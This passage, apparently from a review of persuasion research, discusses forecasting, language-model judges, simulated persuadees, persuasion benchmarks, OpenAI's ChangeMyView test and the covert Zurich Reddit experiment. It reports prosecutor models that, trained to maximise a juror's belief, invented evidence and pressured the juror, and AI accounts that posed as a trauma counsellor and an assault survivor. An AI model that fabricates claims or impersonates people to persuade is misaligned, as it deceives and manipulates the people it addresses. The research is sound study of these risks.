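People need an accurate picture of their audience even when they set their own reactions aside. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that sceptics judge their own side by its most outspoken members, who are more extreme than the average sceptic. The mask forecasters made a different mistake, expecting the messages to work better on Democrats than on Republicans. Among Democrats, the messages and outcomes with higher forecasts tended to have lower measured effects (a correlation of −0.63). The forecasters may have assumed that people who like masks would respond well to messages about masks, but many of those people already wore them.

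If forecasters made different mistakes, averaging their forecasts would cancel some of them. Stafford reports that the political professionals disagreed with one another, so averaging might improve their forecasts. Averaging did not make the mask forecasts accurate, but the effects were so close to zero that there was little to predict.

### Bad forecasters and unpredictable results

Noisy experiments can make good forecasts look bad, just as they can with ratings. The relationship is

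Correlation with measured effects = (correlation with true effects) × √reliability

Here, reliability is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from real differences between the messages. Suppose the true effects of a set of arguments about the flats have a standard deviation of 1 point, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The table shows how often two forecasters would pick the argument that wins the experiment. One knows the true effects exactly, and the other's forecasts correlate at 0.3 with them.

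| Readers per argument | Perfect forecaster | Forecaster with some skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 51% |
| 100 | 62% | 54% |
| 400 | 71% | 56% |
| 1,600 | 82% | 58% |

In the climate experiment, each article had only about ten readers, so even a perfect forecaster might have seemed to be guessing. The failure to rank the articles is therefore very weak evidence of how well the forecasters can predict persuasion. The sceptics' mistake about backfire is better established, because it concerns the average across more than 600 readers.

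Broockman and colleagues' experiment averaged at most about 390 readers per message. If their messages differed as much as the invented arguments do, excellent forecasters would have stood out clearly. Forecasters with some skill would have been right about 56% of the time, which many people would call barely better than chance. The study is therefore strong evidence that professionals can't reliably spot the best message, but weaker evidence that they have no skill.

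Deltas are also unpredictable because each depends on one person. If a reply has a 30% chance of winning over a particular poster, the best yes-or-no forecast is "no", and it will be wrong three times in ten however well the forecaster understands the poster. *Change My View?* therefore emphasises calibration over raw accuracy. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 30% of the replies given a 30% chance earn a delta.

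When a model predicts better than people from similar information, it sometimes shows that the people missed something. Rescala and colleagues trained a statistical model on voters' characteristics, and it correctly predicted their pre-debate positions more than 55% of the time, compared with 39.3% for crowdworkers. The model had an advantage because it had learned from other voters' answers and could also use voters' stances on other issues. Still, voters' positions were clearly more predictable than the crowdworkers' guesses suggested.

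Experiments on messages could include a similar check. Researchers could randomly split the participants in half, measure every message's effect in each half, and correlate the two sets of results. If the correlation is close to zero, the experiment can't rank the messages, and even good forecasts would look poor. If the halves agree well but the forecasts still don't match them, the mismatch is due to errors in the forecasts.

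## Language models as judges and as stand-ins for the audience

A randomised experiment may need thousands of readers to show whether an argument about rents works better than one about local shops, and neither experts nor laypeople can reliably guess the result. A language model can score both arguments in seconds. Some researchers train a model to reproduce annotators' scores. Others ask a general-purpose model which text is more persuasive (an LLM judge), or have a model play a reader and report whether that reader's mind has changed (a simulated persuadee).

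### What the scores are based on

Pauli and colleagues built their scorer by training an existing language model, DeBERTaV3-Large, to predict the annotators' average score for each pair in Persuasive-Pairs, their dataset of texts and rewrites. They trained it on each pair in both orders, so that swapping the two texts would reverse the sign of the score. The scorer still worked well on types of text that they had left out of its training, though it tended to underestimate the most extreme scores.

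When the model LLaMA 3 paraphrased texts without any instruction about persuasion, the scorer rated the paraphrases as less persuasive than the originals, by 0.77 points on average. In a follow-up check, new annotators also rated the paraphrases as less persuasive, by 1.13 points.

A trained scorer predicts how people would answer the question its annotators were given. These annotators looked for persuasive language, so a high score predicts that similar people would find the language persuasive. LLaMA 3 got much higher scores when Pauli and colleagues told it to write as a tabloid journalist than as a journalist on a scientific magazine. That result makes sense for a measure of style, but a tabloid version of the flats reply might irritate the poster. Because the scorer learned from averaged judgements, a score near zero can also hide disagreement between annotators.

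An LLM judge's standards are harder to trace. Researchers describe the task in a prompt, and the model answers using what it learned about persuasive writing from its training data and later feedback. Researchers can compare its choices with people's but can't look up whose judgements it is imitating.

A simulated persuadee can state an opinion before and after reading, so its answers look more like a persuasion outcome than a judge's rating does. But the model has no personal stake in the issue, and its answers depend on the opinions and habits it acquired in training and on the character described in the prompt. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes simulated persuadees as often "unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily obstinate". In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) reran a test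 in which a simulated persuadee receives harmless requests. When the prompt didn't tell it to resist, it accepted almost all of them, so the success rate depended more on the prompt than on the persuader.

### An LLM judge compared with a panel of readers

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) developed a system that plans an argument step by step, choosing a subtopic and a structure (such as giving an example) for each step. They used it to write 5,000 arguments on each of five topics and had LLM judges compare them in pairs. They then tested one judge, GPT-5-mini, against people on one topic, a ban on single-use plastics.

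The test used 50 pairs of arguments, all in favour of the ban. Each of 288 participants read ten pairs, so about 58 people judged each pair. They chose the more persuasive argument in each pair and could not declare a tie. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority in 72% of pairs.

The judge was probably about as good as a typical participant at predicting the majority's choice. It agreed with the majority on 36 of 50 pairs (72%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points), while a single participant sided with the majority 65.2% of the time. Fifty pairs are too few to show that the judge was better. The 56% figure is a less fair comparison because it measures agreement between two individuals, and a majority's choice is more stable than an individual's.

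Bamberger and colleagues also removed one participant at a time and checked whether the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as well as that participant had. It did so in 84.1% of comparisons, but a judge that tossed a coin would score about 67%, because the judge gets credit whenever it makes the same choice as the participant. The coin would lose only when the participant sided with the majority and the coin didn't, which would happen in 0.652 × 0.5, or about 33%, of comparisons.

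The study still gives reasonable evidence that GPT-5-mini can replace a panel of annotators on this topic. It doesn't show that the model can identify the arguments that change more minds, because participants only chose between arguments, and their support for the ban wasn't measured before or after. Bamberger and colleagues describe their scores as measuring argument quality, keep "persuasiveness" for an argument's effect on a reader, and propose experiments that measure beliefs before and after reading.

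Agreement with labels does put limits on how well a judge can track outcomes, but the limits are wide. If a judge's scores correlate at r with the labels, and the labels correlate at s with changed minds, then the judge's correlation with changed minds must lie in the range

r·s ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and s is 0.45, the ceiling in the earlier example of annotators who all like polished writing. The range is then 0.36 ± 0.54, or about −0.18 to 0.90. A judge that agrees closely with annotators could be an excellent guide to persuasion or a slightly misleading one, and only data on outcomes can narrow the range.

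People and models may also agree because they share a bias. In the main version of the system, an argument's length accounted for 48% to 63% of the variance in the LLM judges' scores, depending on the topic. Bamberger and colleagues adjusted for length in their later analyses. But if participants also favoured longer arguments, that preference would raise their agreement with the models, whether or not the extra words persuaded anyone.

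### Models in the place of the poster

In August 2026, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compared language models playing the person being persuaded with records of real people changing their minds. The researchers took 2,262 posts from ChangeMyView and made 3,016 pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply that had directly won a delta and one randomly chosen reply to the same post that hadn't. The researchers told eight language models to play the poster, showed them one reply at a time and asked whether it had changed their view. They told the models that a substantial adjustment would count, as well as a complete reversal.

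The models' answers agreed only slightly with the posters' decisions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had won deltas, these values mean that GPT-4o-mini was right about 54% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models made similar mistakes. Even the two models that agreed least with each other had a kappa of 0.190, higher than any model's kappa with the posters. Averaging several models' answers would therefore probably leave much of the error, just as adding annotators doesn't remove a taste they all share.

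To find out which features of the text mattered, the researchers fitted one statistical model to the posters' deltas and another to the language models' answers. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means more of a feature went with more changes of view, and a ratio below 1 means fewer. An asterisk marks ratios that the researchers couldn't distinguish from 1.

| Feature | Posters | Language models |
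|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply's vocabulary differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99* | 1.16 |

Like the posters, the models gave weight to length and links, but they gave too little to new content. Replies whose vocabulary differed from the post's were more likely to win a delta but less likely to persuade the models. If a post was only about traffic, for example, an argument about rents might be less likely to persuade the simulated poster than the real one. The models were also harder to persuade than the real posters when the original post was long.

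The researchers had GPT-5.1 label each reply's appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 41.7% of real posters but, on average, only 24.3% of simulated ones. This difference is uncertain because only about 60 replies, or 1% of the data, were of this kind. When a reply combined an appeal to credibility with other appeals, simulated posters were persuaded more often than real ones. Agreement between simulated and real posters did not differ consistently between posts about facts, values and policies.

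The wording of the task strongly affected the models' answers. In a second version, the researchers asked the same models to predict, as outside observers, whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight answered "yes" less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered "yes" for about 80% of replies when it played the poster and for about 20% as an observer. Its error rate was similar in both roles (45.6% and 46.8%). Anyone who used it to estimate how persuasive ChangeMyView replies are would get a high estimate from the first prompt and a low one from the second.

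These results are strong evidence against using the models to replace individual posters, but they don't show that people would do better. The researchers didn't test people on the same task, and a delta depends partly on things the post doesn't mention, such as the poster's other beliefs. The models might be more accurate at predicting a reply's average effect on many readers, which this study didn't measure.

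Choosing between two replies is easier than judging one at a time. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 which of two ChangeMyView replies was more persuasive. LLaMA 3 chose the delta-winning reply 65% of the time, Mixtral 62% and Gemma 2 57%, compared with about 60% when choosing by length alone.

Hoang and colleagues got better results by using the models to describe replies rather than judge them. Each model rated every reply from one to five on eight features, such as how interesting the reply would be if it were true. The researchers then trained a separate classifier to predict deltas from these ratings. The classifier was right about 73% of the time with ratings from LLaMA 3 or Mixtral, and 82% with ratings from Gemma 2, which had performed worst when judging replies directly. The ratings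 seem to contain information about deltas that was not reflected in the models' direct answers.

The 82% needs an independent check, though. The dataset has been public since 2016, so the models' training data may include some of the discussions. The models also rated both replies in a pair together, so a tendency to favour the first reply could have helped the classifier if the winners usually came first. Still, training on deltas is promising because the classifier learns from recorded changes of mind and can give little weight to features that annotators merely like.

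### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Companies and researchers often use automatically scored tests to compare how persuasive language models are. If these tests all measured one ability, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this in October 2026 by running nine published tests on the same fifteen models, which ranged from the small Llama 3.2 to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used GPT-4.1 mini for every simulated persuadee and GPT-4o for every judge, so differences between the rankings couldn't come from the tests using different persuadee or judge models.

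The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores on each test and their general capability. The researchers measured general capability with two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions.

| Test | What the model had to do | What the score was based on | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about society or politics | Simulated persuadee's opinion before and after | 0.90 |
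| Rationale | Justify preferring one debate argument to another | LLM judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Simulated persuadee's intentions before and after | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text sound more persuasive | Pauli and colleagues' trained scorer | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret word without noticing | Whether the simulated persuadee did so | 0.58 |
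| Benign Request | Talk someone reluctant into a harmless request | LLM judge | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain a donation | Amount the simulated persuadee gave | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince someone of a falsehood | Simulated persuadee's answer to a question | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | The other two debaters' answers | Not calculated |

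Seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 was first on two and last on another. Eight of the tests were reliable, meaning that the models ranked similarly on each half of a test's items. Mislead Debate was the exception, partly because the researchers had limited message length. Among the eight reliable tests, the average rank correlation between rankings was only 0.25, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.50. The two most similar rankings had a correlation of 0.73.

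Random noise can't explain much of this disagreement. Researchers can estimate how closely two tests would agree without noise by dividing their correlation by √(rₐ·r_b), where rₐ and r_b are the tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.9, for example, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.28. After this correction, the average correlation for the eight tests was 0.29, well below the 0.7 that researchers commonly expect from two measures of the same thing.

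The smallest models scored poorly on most of the tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own computers, and zero among the five they accessed through companies' services, which included the most capable models. Five models are very few for calculating a correlation, but the choice of test seems to matter most for the most capable models, which are the ones regulators mainly want to compare.

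Refusals account for part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play MakeMeSay at all, and it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay. Refusals scored zero, so a model could come last because it refused to play. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

Models also refused in less obvious ways. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined the task, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead of defending it. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that defended the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Counting only these paragraphs also raised the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. A model can therefore score low on a manipulation test because it refuses to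 manipulate, rather than because it lacks the ability.

General capability explains some of the agreement that remains. Six of the eight reliable tests tended to rank more capable models higher, so two tests could agree because of capability alone. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, for example, fell from 0.56 to −0.01 when the researchers adjusted for capability. Across all eight tests, the adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. Agreement between two tests is therefore weaker evidence that both measure persuasion in particular. Capability may still matter to persuasion, since a model that can't follow an argument will probably persuade fewer people.

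Dementaviciute and colleagues sorted the tests by whether they scored the argument, a change of belief or a behaviour. If the difference between labels and outcomes explained the disagreement between tests, those in the same group should agree more than those in different groups. Instead, the average correlation was 0.13 within groups and 0.30 between groups, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

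The kind of task seemed to matter more. Results from the five tests of honest persuasion agreed moderately with each other, at 0.56, while results from the three reliable tests of manipulation did not agree with each other or with the rest. However, the researchers had tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings.

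Eight tests are too few to settle the question. Only two of them scored arguments, so only one correlation measures how well tests of that kind agree. All the changes of belief were measured in GPT-4.1 mini, so even a clear pattern would have shown only how labels compare with a simulated persuadee. The choice of persuadee can also matter. Reduce Meat used two simulated characters, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the rankings they produced had a correlation of −0.30.

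### Writing for the scorer

Errors in a scorer have larger effects when people use it to choose or train the writer. Suppose a campaign has a model write many arguments for the flats and keeps the one with the highest persuasiveness score. The arguments' true effects on support have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the scores correlate at 0.25 with those effects, roughly the value implied by O'Keefe's 58%. If both follow a bell curve, the campaign can expect these results:

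| Arguments written | Winner's score, in standard deviations above average | Winner's expected extra effect | Extra effect of the truly best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |

Choosing by score helps a little here. But most of the winner's advantage in score comes from qualities that the scorer likes but that don't change minds, so the scores alone make it look more exceptional than it is.

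The calculation also assumes that the correlation stays at 0.25 among the highest-scoring texts. Training makes this less likely, because it pushes the writer towards texts unlike those that annotators labelled. Pauli and colleagues' annotators looked for devices such as exaggeration and name-calling. A model trained to score highly on their scorer could therefore learn to call opponents of the flats heartless in every sentence, and its score could keep rising long after readers had stopped paying attention.

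Bamberger and colleagues show that a writer can raise an LLM judge's scores. They used the scores from their 5,000 arguments about plastics to predict which unused plans would do best, then wrote 250 new arguments from the top 50. The LLM judge preferred these to arguments of similar length from random plans in 78.7% of comparisons, and to arguments of similar length from the original top 5% in 68%. The second figure fell to between 31% and 36% when the system had more freedom to turn a plan into prose. The researchers didn't ask people to compare the new arguments or measure whether the arguments changed anyone's opinion, so the gains could reflect better persuasion or only the judge's preferences.

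Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring And Improving Persuasiveness Of Large Language Models*, trained small models on a different kind of label, likes on tweets. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, describe the data as 1.57 million pairs of promotional tweets. The tweets in each pair came from one author at about the same time and had similar content, but one had many more likes. The training raised the models' scores on an automated benchmark. Likes resemble upvotes on ChangeMyView, so this approach could also teach a model to write tweets that please people who already agree.

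Other researchers train the writer against a simulated persuadee. In *ToMAP* (2025), the writer's reward depends on how much of the remaining room for agreement it gains:

Reward = (agreement after − agreement before) / (1 − agreement before)

Raising agreement from 0.2 to 0.4 earns 0.25, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.5, because there was less room left.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied what a writer learns from this kind of reward. They used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability over three rounds.

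Before training, two versions of the prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's belief from 0.1 by an average of 0.49 and 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. But the number of claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". They also invented more facts in two settings they had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about nutrition.

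Both logical appeals and false or coercive tactics were associated with large changes in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between honesty and persuasiveness by combining instructions on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the prosecutor to recognise invented claims did not reliably help.

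These prosecutors were trying to please a simulated persuadee, but a scorer trained on labels that don't measure truth, such as Habernal and Gurevych's, could encourage the same behaviour. Real readers might also believe an invented claim, at least until someone corrected it, so an increase in persuasion wouldn't prove that the training had gone well.

There is little evidence for training models on people's actual changes of opinion, although doing so would seem to avoid the gap between labels and outcomes. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a model in stages and tested it on 835 people. A stage in which the model imitated persuasive arguments increased readers' attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with an earlier version trained on conspiracy websites. That stage used no record of how well the arguments had worked. The next stage trained the model to prefer arguments after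 which readers had changed their ratings more, and it added only 0.03 standard deviations.

With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error on that last figure is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the records may have helped somewhat. The records were also noisy, because each preference compared one reader's change with another's. A reader who was already wavering could make a weak argument look strong, and the model would then learn to imitate it.

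## Two tests of AI persuasion built on the same Reddit forum

Two well-known tests of AI persuasion used the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. OpenAI had its models answer existing posts and asked people to rate the answers, which produced persuasiveness labels. Researchers at the University of Zurich measured persuasion outcomes. They posted AI-written replies on the live forum, without telling its users, and counted how many earned a delta, the mark for a reply that changed the poster's view. Both teams reported percentiles, which makes their results look easier to compare than they are.

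### OpenAI's ratings of model replies

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition of the highest level of persuasion risk, "Critical", in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A model would reach that level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

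The test itself was much more modest. In its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) describes collecting posts from ChangeMyView along with "existing persuasive human responses", then prompting models to write replies of their own. Evaluators saw a post with either a human reply or an AI reply and graded how persuasive it was from 1 to 5. From 3,000 such evaluations, OpenAI calculated

Percentile = probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply

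GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini all scored about 80% to 90%. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95%. It rated o1's persuasion risk as Medium because o1's writing was about as persuasive as people's but didn't outperform that of the best human writers. When OpenAI repeated the test with o3-mini in early 2025, the model scored in the same range. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022, had reached only the 38th percentile.

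OpenAI didn't explain how it decided which human replies were "persuasive". If it chose replies that had won deltas, its models outscored texts that had changed someone's mind, but nobody knew whether the models' own replies would change anyone's. Dönmez and Falenska's comparison left the same question unanswered, and their 83% is close to OpenAI's figures.

### What a percentile hides

The percentile depends only on which reply gets the higher rating. It doesn't measure how large the difference is or whether either reply is good, as some invented results show.

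| Ratings of AI replies | Ratings of human replies | Chance that the AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 | All 1 | 100% |
| All 5 | All 1 | 100% |
| All 4 | Half 3, half 5 | 50% |
| All 5 | 90% are 4, 10% are 5 | 90% |

The AI reaches the top of the scale in both rows, even though evaluators in the first row thought poorly of everything they read, and perhaps no reply would have changed anyone's mind. In the second row, evaluators gave the AI the highest possible rating every time.

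The last row shows a problem with the 95% threshold. The AI replies can't be rated higher than 5, but they outscore only 90% of the human replies because the other 10% also got a 5. If evaluators gave a 5 to more than 5% of the human replies, no model could have passed the threshold. Counting each tie as half a win would raise that limit to 10%, but it is quite possible that more than 10% of the human replies got a 5, because OpenAI had picked them for being persuasive. Staying below 95% is therefore weak evidence that a model was not superhuman.

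Ties also make the lower scores hard to interpret. Suppose evaluators give both AI and human replies 10% 1s, 20% 2s, 40% 3s, 20% 4s and 10% 5s. A random AI reply and a random human reply then tie 26% of the time, and each outscores the other 37% of the time. If OpenAI counted only outright wins, as its definition suggests, ChatGPT-3.5's 38th percentile could mean that it was about as good as the human writers.

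OpenAI could have used the forum's own records to investigate the larger question of whether higher-rated replies change more minds. If evaluators had rated human replies with and without deltas, OpenAI could have checked whether the replies with deltas scored higher. Guo and colleagues' reservists could distinguish the two to some extent, so ratings of this kind probably contain some information about persuasion. But that result comes from human comments, and evaluators may like things about AI writing, such as its polish, that make little difference to a poster.

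### What OpenAI did with persuasion afterwards

OpenAI soon dropped the test. When it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real-world risks depend not only on the writing but also on how someone personalises and distributes it, and on how people encounter it over time (OpenAI, 2025). This is a fair criticism of a test in which an evaluator reads a single reply. But the two persuasion tests that OpenAI kept, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, involved no human readers, since GPT-4o played the person being persuaded in both.

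In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, but didn't specify which ones it failed, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It would rely instead on rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before releasing them.

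Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion requires a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk. Part of the difficulty may have been that no rating of forum replies could show how close a model was to the Critical level, which concerned what a model could get people to do.

Persuasion has since returned to OpenAI's policies in a limited way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch an influence campaign, but it doesn't measure how many minds the campaign changed. OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, though Constantin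 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces this to concerns about hacking. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still don't include persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework.

### AI replies on the live forum

The Zurich researchers wanted to test AI persuasion outside a controlled study, on people who didn't know they were being observed. They described their results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract. From November 2024 to March 2025, their accounts commented on 1,061 new posts.

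A language model screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both kinds came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third kind, written in the community's style, came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

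For every post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an LLM judge picked one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes later. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
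| Community-styled AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers also compared these rates with those of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies had a higher rate than 99% of these users and 98% of the "experts", a subset who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

### Which comparisons were fair

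Random assignment covered only the three kinds of AI reply, so the comparison between personalised and generic replies is fair, but it is too imprecise to show whether personalisation helped. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference of 1.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so personalisation could have raised the success rate by half or lowered it considerably.

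Community-styled replies did 7.8 points worse than generic ones, slightly more than the margin of error. This is surprising because they came from the only model trained on replies that had changed minds. But the groups also used different models, so the training may not be the reason. Human comments that win deltas may also succeed partly because of things a model can't learn from the text, such as the commenter's reputation or a good match with the poster.

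The human comments were not randomly assigned, so the main comparison, in which AI replies did three to six times better than people, is observational. The researchers reasonably counted only direct replies to the post, which the forum's rules require to challenge the poster's view. They also counted a human comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the thread below it, which probably favours the humans. People could also choose posts they knew something about, while the AI accounts had to answer whatever post came up.

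Other differences favoured the AI. A person usually posts whatever they have written, while the system posted the best of 16 drafts. The AI replies also arrived early, which Tan and colleagues found is a large advantage. The Zurich researchers say their results held after they adjusted for the time between the post and each comment. That should remove much of the advantage, but perhaps not all of it, because a comment posted after 15 minutes might be the second on one post and the twentieth on another.

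The researchers also discarded every post that its author later deleted, leaving 478 of the original 1,061. This could have inflated the AI's success rate if posters who rejected its argument were more likely to delete their posts. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta for the AI, and the groups were equal in size, its overall success rate would fall from about 14.6% to about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The true human rate might also be lower, because the researchers didn't state whether the baseline excluded deleted posts.

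These problems probably don't explain the whole gap, particularly since the AI also did better than nearly all the experts. But even a fair comparison of comments wouldn't show how many more people changed their minds because of the AI. Every post in the experiment got an AI reply, so there were no posts without one to compare against.

Suppose that, without an AI reply, 30 out of 100 posters would award a delta to a human comment. With an AI reply, 17 posters give the AI a delta and another 15 give one only to a human, for a total of 32. The AI's success rate is 17%, but only two more posters changed their minds than would have without it. The other 15 who gave the AI a delta would have heard a similar argument from someone else. These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be anything from close to zero to nearly 17 points. Leaving a random third of the posts without an AI reply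 would have made it possible to measure the effect.

### Hidden authorship and invented lives

Posters thought they were arguing with people, so the results concern AI text that readers take to be human. The success rate might have been lower, or otherwise different, if the comments had been labelled as AI-written. The researchers report that no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments, and they take this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

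Some of the accounts also claimed experiences that no model has had. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In the flats example, such an account could have written the whole reply, including the claim to have driven a bus along the congested road for nine years. If the poster then awarded a delta, they might have been persuaded by the argument about rents or by a bus driver's assurance that the traffic would be fine.

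The abstract doesn't give the number of comments with invented identities or a separate success rate for them. These comments may have been too rare to matter, or they may have produced much of the AI's advantage. The researchers could have tested this by randomly assigning some posts to receive replies without personal claims. The invented identities also make the comparison with people less fair, because the AI could make up the most useful biography for each post, which an honest commenter can't do.

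In October 2026, Linch argued in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the deceit makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. That is a good reason to take the result seriously as an estimate of what deceptive accounts can achieve. But the result is not evidence that AI writes better arguments than people, since a person who lied might have done just as well.

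### Consent, the authors' defence and the paper's fate

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after the AI accounts had finished commenting. The moderators told users in late April 2025. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports their objection that users hadn't come "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same forum without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it.

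Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company said it was making formal legal demands (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research also judged the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, and wrote that the researchers had failed the people they may have manipulated.

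The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended their decision. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they wrote that, given the topic's importance to society, "it was crucial to conduct a study of this kind". The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the project. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university had warned the principal investigator but initially stood by the approval. It then announced an investigation and a review of how it assesses such studies. The researchers decided not to publish the results.

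Their defence is partly convincing, because people behave differently when they know they are in a study, and anyone planning a covert influence campaign would not ask for consent. But an important question justifies an experiment only if the experiment can answer it. This one couldn't show how many minds the AI changed, or whether its arguments were better than people's. Leaving some posts without AI replies for comparison would have improved the evidence and deceived fewer people.

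The researchers could also have taken a middle course by asking forum users to agree in advance that AI might write some of the replies to their posts over the next few months. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than other users, but they would still have been arguing about their own opinions on their usual forum. Volunteers could also have decided whether to let a model guess their ethnicity and politics from their old comments.

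### What each test could establish

Linch compares the two tests and reports that GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test and the 98th in the Zurich test on the live forum. Linch takes this as a sign that OpenAI's test understated what AI can do. But the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's is the chance that one AI reply outscores one human reply, and the Zurich figure is the share of individual users whose success rate was lower than the AI's.

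Converting the Zurich result to OpenAI's measure shows how much this matters. If a delta counts as a higher score than no delta, a personalised AI comment beats a random human comment when the AI wins a delta and the human doesn't:

0.180 × (1 − 0.027) ≈ 0.175

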